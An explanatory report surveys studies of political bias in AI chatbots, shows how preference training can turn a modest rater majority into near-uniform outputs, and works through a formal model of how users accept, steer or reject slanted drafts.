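In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), Hall reports that participants saw different political slants in three models' answers about the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because the death penalty gives people no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and participants saw its answer as left-leaning. They rated a Google model's answer as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning. All three models answered the same question, so its wording can't explain the difference.

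Disagreement over the death penalty is mainly about values, so participants are unlikely to have mistaken a plain fact for a slant. The strongest evidence is that Democrats and Republicans agree on the direction of the slant.

In a later round, with models released by late summer 2025, participants again rated all the major models except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models. In the first round, they saw one at seven of eight companies, but the slant may not have shrunk, because that figure counts companies rather than models.

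Developers have measured their own models and found less of a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses thousands of prompts and automated scoring to test for even-handedness, meaning that a model analyzes opposing views with equal depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about as well as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade their own models and that models' ratings of political bias often differ from Americans' ratings. The tests also measure different things, since a model could write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request and still argue for abolition when a user asks about it.

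### Grok's place on the scale

Grok's reported position has varied more than any other model's. In late summer 2025, Americans rated it the most left-slanted of the major models. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 test by the company Forum AI, Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. In the Post test soon afterwards, Grok gave more purely left-leaning answers than purely right-leaning ones.

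xAI released several versions of Grok over this period, so some of the change may be real. But the two 2026 tests were only weeks apart, which makes a difference in method the more likely explanation for their disagreement. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Its headline result, that answers about elections failed 90% of the time, combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it doesn't reveal how often the answers were slanted.

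The results are more consistent on individual issues. In the Post test, Grok took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, and in Sweden it was more conservative than the other models on both gender proposals. A single left–right score would obscure this because Grok's progressive answers elsewhere partly offset its conservative answers on gender.

### Results by issue

Röttger and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown by issue, although the eight models they tested date from November 2024. Every model had a default stance on at least 70% of the 212 issues in IssueBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues: it was usually neutral on 69 of them and usually took a side on the other 111.

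Some of these stances are ones almost everyone would want. GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively about subjects such as domestic violence, racism and the Holocaust. It was consistently neutral on the ethics of abortion and genetic engineering. It was consistently positive about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, on which Americans are divided.

The wording of the issues may explain part of this pattern, as with the templates Chalkidis tested. "The ethics of abortion" is a topic for discussion, but "the reduction of carbon emissions" is a goal, and a text about a goal will often support it.

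The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues with matching voter data. On the scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour), their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On same-sex marriage, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, close to Democratic voters, while Republican voters scored −0.24.

On 10 of the 20 issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party, mostly in the progressive direction, so they don't write like typical Democrats. Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, but the models scored around −0.5. Narrowing could produce some of this extremity, because a model that always takes a party's majority view will score further from zero than the party's voters do. But narrowing towards the view of Americans as a whole can't explain the models'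 score on the death penalty, which most Americans support.

The models were also very similar to each other. Röttger and colleagues compared how often each model took each stance, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The largest average difference between any two models was 0.02, so switching between them would rarely have helped a user avoid a slant she disliked.

The main exceptions concerned China. Alibaba's Qwen often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions there, while the other models were clearly negative. Qwen also usually wrote positively about China's political system, while the others tended to be more critical. These differences have little to do with the American left and right, so a test built around the two American parties would not have found them.

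The current models in the Swedish study also resemble each other, though less uniformly. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral tend to support the same proposals most strongly, and each has an average correlation of around 0.8 with the other five models. Grok's average is 0.63. ChatGPT's is 0.77, so it ranks the proposals much as the others do, but its texts are closer to neutral.

### Religion and public opinion in Asia

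Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared models' answers with Pew surveys of 12 Asian countries and territories, including India, Indonesia, Japan and Sri Lanka. They asked the models the questions in English and in local languages. On the measure of agreement used in OpinionQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.2% on questions that didn't mention religion and about 90.2% on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. They conclude that models represent public opinion well on broad social issues but consistently fail to do so on religion.

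The results for these two models support a weaker conclusion. On two other measures of distance that Shankar and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini was about equally far from the public on both kinds of question, and Gemini was slightly closer on religion. Even on the main score, GPT-4o-mini did worse on questions that mentioned demographic matters such as age, income or education (88.8%) than on religion. It is also hard to say how good 95% is without knowing what an even split of answers would score.

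Some smaller open models did much worse. On religious questions in Taiwan, Llama 3.2's answers differed from the public's by more than 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, in both English and Chinese. But this was the one-billion-parameter version, which is tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't tell us much about the chatbots most people use.

In a separate test, Shankar and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a positive and a negative scenario about people of various Indian religious identities and asked which was more plausible. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and subtracted the positive rating from the negative one. A difference above zero means the model tended to choose the negative scenarios as more plausible for that group. The difference was +28.9 for Shia Muslims, +23.3 for Sunni Muslims, +16.8 for Jains and +16.5 for Parsis, but −13.0 for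 Hindus and −9.3 for Sikhs.

If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, a gap of 29 points means that the negative scenario would win about 54% of the time. This tendency is small in any single answer but could add up over many. It is also a different problem from a mismatch in opinion, because a model could reproduce the views of Indian Jains perfectly and still rate negative scenarios about Jains as too plausible, or misrepresent their views without having that bias.

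### Groups that models represent poorly

In the United States, the evidence of a mismatch is most consistent for Republicans, whose positions are further from the models' texts on most partisan issues and who see the strongest slant in the answers. But Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) found in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* that ChatGPT's values also differ from those of the average American. The death penalty is a clear case, because a model that produces only arguments for abolition does not reflect the views of a majority of Americans or of about half of Democratic voters.

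In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that models poorly matched the views of people over 65 and widowed people, but the models they tested are now several generations old. The Post and Swedish tests compare models with political sides or parties, so they can't show whether the gap with older people has closed. The evidence on religious groups in India concerns unfavourable descriptions and doesn't establish that models misrepresent what Shia Muslims or Parsis believe.

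### What depends on the country, the issue and the method

Studies in the United States have found a leftward lean using methods as different as readers' ratings, writing tasks and direct questions. The lean is also common among models built elsewhere. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East and found most of them to be centre-left or left. Gemini, however, was the most balanced or least slanted model in both the reader ratings and the Post test, so a widely used model can lean much less than its competitors.

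Outside the United States, the results depend more on what researchers ask. A Danish study used a voting advice questionnaire from the 2022 general election and placed the models in the centre or to the left of it. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that the study also found that all the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. The Swedish study took some of its proposals from a similar questionnaire by the same publisher, Altinget, and found no clear preference for any party. A request for voting advice pushes a model to name a party, but it can write an essay on a single proposal without mentioning one. A small lean could therefore decide which party a model recommends, even if it makes little difference to any one essay.

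## Why does training produce the gap?

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage can push its answers further left or narrow their range. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations, and preference training adjusts it further using people's comparisons of outputs. Most of the evidence comes from open models, because researchers can inspect their training data and compare versions from different stages.

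### The source texts

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the training sets of three open models, leaving out code and mathematics. Language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training set | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
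| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Few of the documents are political, but left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in every set. The true left-to-right ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning texts in a test on labelled news articles.

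The study also measured how far the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state and stricter migration rules, and compared this with the models' answers to 239 political statements. The average correlation was 0.88, so the models tended to support the policies that their training texts supported.

This is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. The correlation rests on only eight policies, and the four pretraining sets are so similar (their average correlation with each other is 0.96) that a model's answers would also correlate strongly with texts from another model's training set. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative. To show that the texts cause the answers, someone would have to change the texts and retrain the model.

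### Before and after fine-tuning

Ceron and colleagues had data and models from every stage for only one of the three models, OLMo 3. Its base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on all eight policies, though usually less strongly. The fine-tuning texts contain less politics than the pretraining texts, but their stance is significantly stronger on five of the eight policies. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened an existing lean.

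Other comparisons suggest a larger role for fine-tuning. According to *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), earlier American studies found that instruction-tuned models lean further left than their base models. Santurkar and colleagues found base models somewhat to the right. But base models often answer surveys almost at random, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed, and random answers look centrist. Some of the apparent shift may come from models learning to answer survey questions.

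*Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to 12 political questionnaires. On average, the fine-tuned version was more liberal by 11% of a scale's range. Without one questionnaire on sexism, where the difference was 95% of the range, the average falls to about 3%. The base model strongly agreed with every statement on that questionnaire, which may have been because it tends to agree with any statement. Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate the effect of their own fine-tuning and again got 11%, but chatbots have no record of their training to consult.

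In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) found almost no difference in political leaning between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which scored 25.7 and 26.1 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). However, the version labelled "base" may itself be fine-tuned, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

Preference training can turn a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the outputs. Suppose 100 raters compare two drafts of the story about the demonstration. Draft A says "protest", draft B says "riot", and 60 raters prefer A. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one draft to the other:

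P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For this probability to be 0.6, the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B, has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the model to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty discourages strange text that happens to score well, and a number β sets its strength. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, examine where this training leads if it runs to completion. The final probability of an output is proportional to

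starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the starting model produces both drafts equally often, the final odds of A against B are exp(0.41/β), which equals (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the model produces A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model produces A 98% of the time. The draft with "riot", which 40 of the raters preferred, then makes up only about 2% of the outputs, although nobody intended this.

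The starting model matters too. This table shows how often the final model produces draft A when 60% of raters prefer it.

| Starting share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty preserves the starting model's bias, and a weak one exaggerates the raters' majority. Without any penalty, even a 51 to 49 majority would lead the model to give the majority's answer 100% of the time. In the bottom row, no value of β can bring A down to 60%, because the raters' preference for A can only raise its share. Xiao and colleagues point out that the outputs are sure to match the raters only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all answers equal probability, which no real language model does. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically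 disappears.

The same arithmetic applies to political lean. If 55% of raters prefer the more progressive of two answers, a model that starts out equally likely to give either one and is trained with β = 0.1 will give the progressive answer 88% of the time. A model can therefore become strongly slanted even if its raters lean only slightly. This could help explain why Röttger and colleagues found models that were more extreme than the voters of either party.

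Real training does not follow the formula exactly. Developers often stop before the model reaches the final distribution, which reduces the effect, and a real model can express each position in many ways.

### Loss of variety in trained models

Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B. For each request, they generated two responses and calculated how likely the starting model was to produce one rather than the other. This probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. A penalty that keeps the final model close to the starting model will preserve this imbalance.

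But the imbalance may have little to do with viewpoint. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long response is usually far less likely than a short one, even if both make the same argument. The experiment shows how a starting model's preferences can override the raters', but it doesn't show that minority opinions disappear.

The answers of finished models provide more direct evidence. For example, text-davinci-003 often puts over 99% of its probability on one option. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), a review, also cites evidence that reinforcement learning, including training on human feedback, reduces variety in style and expression. It traces part of the narrowing to pretraining, which favours frequent patterns over rare ones, and notes that methods for making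 text more novel often make it less coherent. If raters reward coherence, they may reduce variety without objecting to any particular view.

### What pooled comparisons hide

A 60/40 split can come from two different groups of raters. In one, 60 people firmly prefer "protest" and 40 firmly prefer "riot". In the other, all 100 find the drafts about equally good, and each picks "protest" 60% of the time. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.41 from both. A generative model that always produced "protest" would give 40 people in the first group a draft they dislike, but it would matter little to the second group.

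*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of these students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

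For illustration, suppose 80% of students are high-income and lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons. Because each comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters to her, that answer scores 1.39 lower than one without the grant. If the chatbot is initially equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out, then after training with β = 0.1 it would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

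With more than two possible answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. Suppose there are three drafts, one sympathetic to the marchers, one sympathetic to the police and one balanced, and 100 raters rank them as follows:

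| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Marchers | Balanced | Police |
| 45 | Police | Balanced | Marchers |
| 5 | Balanced | Marchers | Police |
| 5 | Balanced | Police | Marchers |

The balanced draft beats each of the others in 55% of comparisons, so it gets the highest score. If the model starts out equally likely to produce each draft, training with β = 0.1 would make it produce the balanced one 79% of the time and each of the others about 11% of the time, although only ten raters like the balanced draft best. This may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks that draft last, but it is still a narrowing bias if the outputs should match the raters' first choices.

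Borda count also rewards tactical answers. A rater who wants the draft sympathetic to the marchers to win can help it by ranking the balanced draft below the one sympathetic to the police, even if she thinks the balanced draft is better.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much pooling can reduce average satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst possible ratio of the best average that any permitted model could achieve to the average that the trained model achieves. With a distortion of 2, users could end up with half the average satisfaction that was possible. They describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best fit everyone's comparisons, and who may not resemble any real person.

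The size of the distortion depends on how reliably raters choose what they prefer. If raters would choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, each makes one comparison, and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. For the same raters, standard preference training without a penalty can produce a higher distortion, but never above about 6.4.

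With a penalty, the worst case for standard training grows exponentially as raters become more reliable. This can happen if raters mostly see answers that the starting model rarely gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but scores other answers inaccurately, and the penalty forces the final model to choose among those other answers. Nash learning from human feedback stays within the 2.5 limit even with a penalty, because it looks for a mix of outputs that holds up against every permitted alternative.

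These results all concern the worst case over every conceivable population. They prove that comparisons alone can't guarantee a good outcome for users on average, but they don't measure how well current chatbots serve their users.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward model keeps some of that model's values, so its scores don't come only from the raters. The researchers used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built from Google's Gemma had given its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built from Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had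 trained both on the same comparisons.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models, changing only the starting model and the comparisons. The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons. About 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but both models still differed from Qwen. The experiments used small models and single words, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is neither left-wing nor right-wing. They do show that the same raters can produce reward models with different values.

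Two studies of reward models' political opinions seem to conflict. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three open reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. But *Reward Model Perspectives* found that seven open reward models best matched the survey answers of people from the American South with less formal education. The models ranked demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, so the result was not specific to one model.

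UltraRM and a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. It probably comes from how the studies use the scores. If a reward model scores a left-leaning answer just 0.2 above a right-leaning one, the left-leaning answer ranks higher every time. But converting the same scores into an opinion distribution gives a split of about 55 to 45, which will match the groups that are most evenly divided.

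The results in *Reward Model Perspectives* fit this explanation. People with incomes below $30,000 were among the best matched, and people with more extreme ideologies were among the worst. The direction of the scores is a better guide than their size to how a reward model will affect a chatbot, because training can amplify a small gap. If the chatbot is equally likely to give either answer before training and β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of the left-leaning answer leads it to give that answer 88% of the time.

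### Competing explanations of the leftward lean

The source texts are one plausible cause, supported by the correlations described above. Another is the raters who compare outputs. Neuman and colleagues suggest that raters tend to follow guidelines from Western organisations and reward inclusive language that avoids harm, but they don't test this. A proper test would have different groups of raters compare the same outputs under the same guidelines, then train a separate model on each group's choices. None of the studies above did this.

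Some evidence suggests that the guidelines themselves matter. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on each part and tested both with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness. The two parts also contain different conversations, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference, and the test did not measure political lean.

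Fulay and colleagues tested whether training for truthfulness makes models lean left. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the few political examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. On three of the four sets, a simple model that could only detect short word sequences did not show this pattern, so differences in style are unlikely to be the main reason.

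This does not prove that left-leaning statements are more often true, or even that the truthfulness data caused the lean. The reward models may have inherited it from Pythia, the model all 12 started from, given what Christian and colleagues found. Of the four pretraining sets that Ceron and colleagues examined, Pythia's has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents. Truthfulness also doesn't explain GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers on the death penalty and taxes, because the reward models trained on truthfulness tended to prefer the right-leaning statements on both subjects.

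Training for harmlessness could have a similar side effect. All seven chatbots that Neuman and colleagues questioned ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. In the theory of moral psychology they used, liberals emphasise the first two values, while conservatives give more weight to the other three. A model that learns to avoid harm above all might therefore sound liberal without any political training. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes this kind of argument further, presenting the lean as unavoidable in models trained to behave well. The explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, such as comparing the political lean of otherwise identical models trained with and without harmlessness data.

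Some of the measured lean may also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. This would not be expected if the models had a fixed ideology.

Companies can also choose a political direction deliberately, and Grok is the most likely example. Khetan and Khetan describe it as tuned for "anti-woke" responses and quote xAI's instruction to pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on loaded political questions. In their role-play test, Grok scored −7.8 on average, while the other seven models scored between +24.8 and +38.6. The judges gave +15.5 to a text written to be balanced. Measured from that score, Grok is further to the right than −7.8 suggests, and the other models are less far to the left than their scores suggest.

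Grok's result suggests that a developer can shift a model's politics, but it doesn't show that other companies chose theirs. The training sets that Ceron and colleagues compared came from different developers and barely overlapped, yet they all leaned left. The text available online explains this shared lean more easily than separate political decisions do. Developers also don't always get the politics they intend. Arya leaned left in the Washington Post test despite Gab's conservative aims.

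## Why do users accept text that does not match their views, and who loses most?

In the formal model that Castro and colleagues first posted in 2023, many users do not fully correct a slanted draft, even if they know exactly how it is slanted. Each correction takes effort, and users stop when the remaining mismatch matters less to them than the effort of removing it. Who loses most depends on whether the generative model's bias is directional or narrowing, and the users with the most unusual views are not the ones whose texts change most.

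### What the user chooses

Let θ be the user's preference on the scale from the demonstration story, where negative is the marchers' side and positive is the police side. As before, the population's preferences form a bell curve with mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p. The model represents these preferences with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, and its default output is μ_A.

A user who wants something other than the default sends a signal s, which stands for all of her steering. The signal is centred on her true preference, but it is noisy, with standard deviation σ_U. A hurried request to be "more sympathetic to the marchers", for instance, doesn't say how much more. The model returns a weighted average of the signal and its own mean:

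output = (1 − w) × s + w × μ_A, where w = σ_U² / (σ_A² + σ_U²)

The weight on the default, w, is close to 1 if the signal is vague and close to 0 if it is precise. The expected fidelity error is

fidelity error = w² × (θ − μ_A)² + (1 − w)² × σ_U²

The first term comes from the pull towards the default, and the second from noise in the signal, which can move the draft too far in either direction.

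A precise signal reduces the error but takes more effort. Castro and colleagues measure the effort by how much information the signal gives about the user's place in the population:

information = ½ × ln(1 + σ_p² / σ_U²)

If σ_p is 1, a signal with a standard deviation of 1 takes 0.35 units of effort. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.5 raises the effort to 0.80, and reducing it to 0.1 raises the effort to 2.31. A perfectly precise signal would take infinite effort, so users can't reliably steer the draft to exactly the text they wanted.

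The steering cost λ puts effort and error on the same scale. It is high when the journalist is on a deadline, and also when she doesn't much care about the slant. She chooses the precision of her signal to make her total loss as small as possible:

total loss = fidelity error + λ × information

She can instead write the article alone, which gives her exactly the text she wants but carries a fixed loss Γ. She does this whenever Γ is lower than her smallest possible loss with the model.

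### Those who accept, those who steer and those who opt out

Castro and colleagues prove that these choices divide users into up to three groups, according to how far their preferences are from the default. Those closest to it accept the draft as it is. Those further away steer the model, giving it more information the further away they are. Those furthest away write alone, because steering would take more effort. In their example about style, a journalist who writes plain news reports may be happy with the first draft, while a satirist would have to spend time guiding the model.

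An example with simple numbers makes the groups concrete. Suppose that the population and the model both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that λ = 1, and that nobody can opt out. The figures for this example, and for its variations below, are a calculation from the paper's formulas, not results that the paper reports. If d is the distance from a user's preference to the default, users with d up to 0.87 accept the default. For everyone else, the best weight on the default is

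w = 1 / (1 + √(4d² − 3))

| Distance from the default | Weight on the default | Distance of her average text from the default | Fidelity error | Cost of steering | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

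In this example, 61% of users accept the default. The total loss keeps rising with the distance between a user's views and the default, so the users with the most unusual views are the worst off. But the fidelity error peaks at a distance of 0.87 and then falls, because users beyond that point start to steer. Users with moderately unusual views therefore publish the texts that differ most from what they would have written. A journalist at a distance of 0.8 publishes an article 0.8 away from the one she would have written, while a journalist at 2 publishes one only 0.43 away, on average.

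Judging the harm only by the finished texts is therefore risky. The journalist at 2 publishes something fairly close to her own view, but about two-thirds of her loss is effort, which readers can't see. Judging only by effort would be just as misleading, because the journalist at 0.8 makes no effort. The variance of all the published texts is about 0.53, roughly half that of the preferences, even though the model represents the population perfectly.

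The third group appears when users can write alone. If Γ = 1, everyone more than about 1.45 from the default does so, and the population splits into 61% who accept the draft, 24% who steer and 15% who write alone. With Γ = 1.4, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, only about one user in 20,000 writes alone. If Γ is below 0.75, nobody steers. For example, a journalist writing a short notice that takes five minutes either uses the draft unchanged or doesn't use it at all.

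### Who gains and loses when the model leans

Now suppose the model's mean moves to +0.5, half a standard deviation towards the police side, and everything else stays the same. Nobody can opt out, and every user knows about the lean.

| User's preference | Loss, unbiased model | Loss, leaning model | Average text, unbiased model | Average text, leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.12 | 1.21 | −1.57 | −1.56 |
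| −1 | 0.85 | 1.01 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.50 |
| +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| +1 | 0.85 | 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| +2 | 1.12 | 1.01 | +1.57 | +1.57 |

The journalist at +1 gains a great deal, because she used to steer the model to get an article that averaged +0.5 and now gets one at +0.5 without any effort. The unbiased model's articles matched the centrist's views perfectly, but she now publishes an article at +0.5 because correcting it isn't worth her time.

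Users near −0.4, just across the centre from the direction of the lean, have the largest additional loss, about 0.62. They used to accept a default close to their view. The new default is 0.9 away, and steering takes enough effort that they correct it only partly. On average they publish at +0.20, on the opposite side of the centre from their own preference. The user at −2 loses only about 0.09 more, because she was already steering hard and needs to steer only slightly more.

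A bias can harm a user without pulling her published text towards it, as happens to the journalist at −1. Her average text moves slightly further towards the marchers' side, from −0.50 to −0.57, and her fidelity error falls from 0.50 to 0.39. The new default is so far from her view that she steers much more precisely, which raises her effort from 0.35 to 0.62. If a researcher compared only her articles before and after the change, the model's lean towards the police would seem to have done her no harm.

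In Proposition 3, Castro and colleagues prove the general rule that a user's loss with the model increases with her distance from its mean. A lean therefore helps everyone whose preference is closer to the new mean than to the old one. Here it helps users above +0.25, about 40% of the population, and hurts the other 60%.

### Why a small lean barely affects average welfare

The average loss in this example rises from 0.51 to 0.57. With a lean one-fifth as large (0.1), it would rise by only about 0.002, or about one twenty-fifth as much.

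Proposition 4 implies that the average loss is lowest when the model's mean matches the population's, and that it hardly changes near that point. A very small lean to the right helps slightly less than half of the users and hurts slightly more than half, by amounts that nearly cancel. But with a lean of 0.1, the user at −1 loses about 0.04 and the user at +1 gains about 0.06, both far more than the change in the average.

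This cancellation does not occur in published texts. A lean of 0.1 moves the average text by about 0.04, and a lean of 0.5 moves it by about 0.19. In this range, the shift is roughly proportional to the lean, while the average welfare loss is much closer to proportional to the square of the lean. A company that monitors only average user welfare could therefore miss a lean that is steadily changing what users publish.

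The average loss also gives a unit of loss the same weight for every user and leaves out readers. A small average loss is therefore weak evidence that a lean is harmless, especially in news, where most of the people an article affects did not help write it.

### Who loses when the model is too narrow

A narrow model has a small σ_A, so it underestimates how common unusual preferences are. This affects users who steer, because the model gives less weight to their signals. Users who accept the default still get μ_A. If a journalist asks for something far from the usual, the model treats more of her request as noise and returns a milder version.

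Giving a user's signal less weight also has an advantage. It corrects some of the noise in her signal when she is close to the average, though when she is far from the average it mostly pulls the draft away from what she wants. Castro and colleagues show in the second part of Proposition 3 that each user is best off with a model whose standard deviation equals her own distance from its mean.

Narrowing bias therefore benefits some users slightly. If the model's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.9 in the example, nobody gains more than 0.01, while the user at 2 loses about 0.05. The average loss rises by about 0.01, five times the increase from shifting the mean by 0.1. Most of the majority gain nothing, because they accept the default either way.

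For the same reason, a model that is slightly too wide can be better than an accurate one. With a standard deviation of 1.1, the user at 2 gains about 0.04, nobody loses more than about 0.02, and the average loss falls slightly. Castro and colleagues prove that a small widening helps on average when everyone uses the model and λ is at least twice the variance of preferences. At that steering cost, everyone within one standard deviation of the mean accepts the default, so the model's width doesn't affect them. The users who steer are all further out, where a wider model suits them better. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the paper's simulations a small widening also helps at lower steering costs.

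This argument against training a model only on typical texts is useful but limited. The proof assumes that nobody can opt out. If the most unusual users write without the model anyway, they have less to gain from a wider one. The paper's measure of loss also leaves out the benefits of suppressing dangerous content, so the result doesn't imply that every restriction on extreme outputs is a mistake.

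A lack of variety in a model's answers also does not prove that it has a narrowing bias in this sense. GPT-4o gave the same answer 200 times when Jang and colleagues asked it to mix two answers, but σ_A concerns how a model responds to a request for something unusual. A model could write the same default article every time and still follow an unusual instruction faithfully. To estimate σ_A, researchers would have to give models requests of varying precision and measure how far the drafts fall short of them.

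### How much of a lean reaches published texts

In the example with a lean of 0.5, the average published text moves by about 0.19, less than 40% of the lean. Users' responses differ sharply across the scale:

- About 45% of users, those between −0.37 and +0.87, accept the default both before and after the change. Their texts move by the full 0.5, which alone would shift the average by 0.22.
- Users between −0.87 and −0.37 used to accept the default and now steer. Most of them end up further towards the marchers' side than before.
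- Users between +0.87 and +1.37 used to steer and now accept the default. Most of them publish something closer to the centre than before.
- Users further out on either side steer in both cases, and their average texts barely move.

The shift in society's texts therefore comes mainly from people near the centre, who have the least reason to complain about the model and make no effort to correct it.

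By Theorem 2, this shift is never larger than the model's own lean. It disappears as the effort of steering falls to zero, because everyone then corrects the draft. It also disappears as the effort of writing alone falls to zero, because everyone then stops using the model. As both kinds of effort become very large, the whole lean passes into the published texts. If everyone uses the model, the shift always grows as steering takes more effort.

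Castro and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest with tools that favour speed over interaction, such as the writing assistant Grammarly, and with tasks that are laborious to do by hand, such as making images. Whether this holds for Grammarly depends on how much text the user is correcting. She can reject a suggested word with one click, but doing so throughout a long article takes time.

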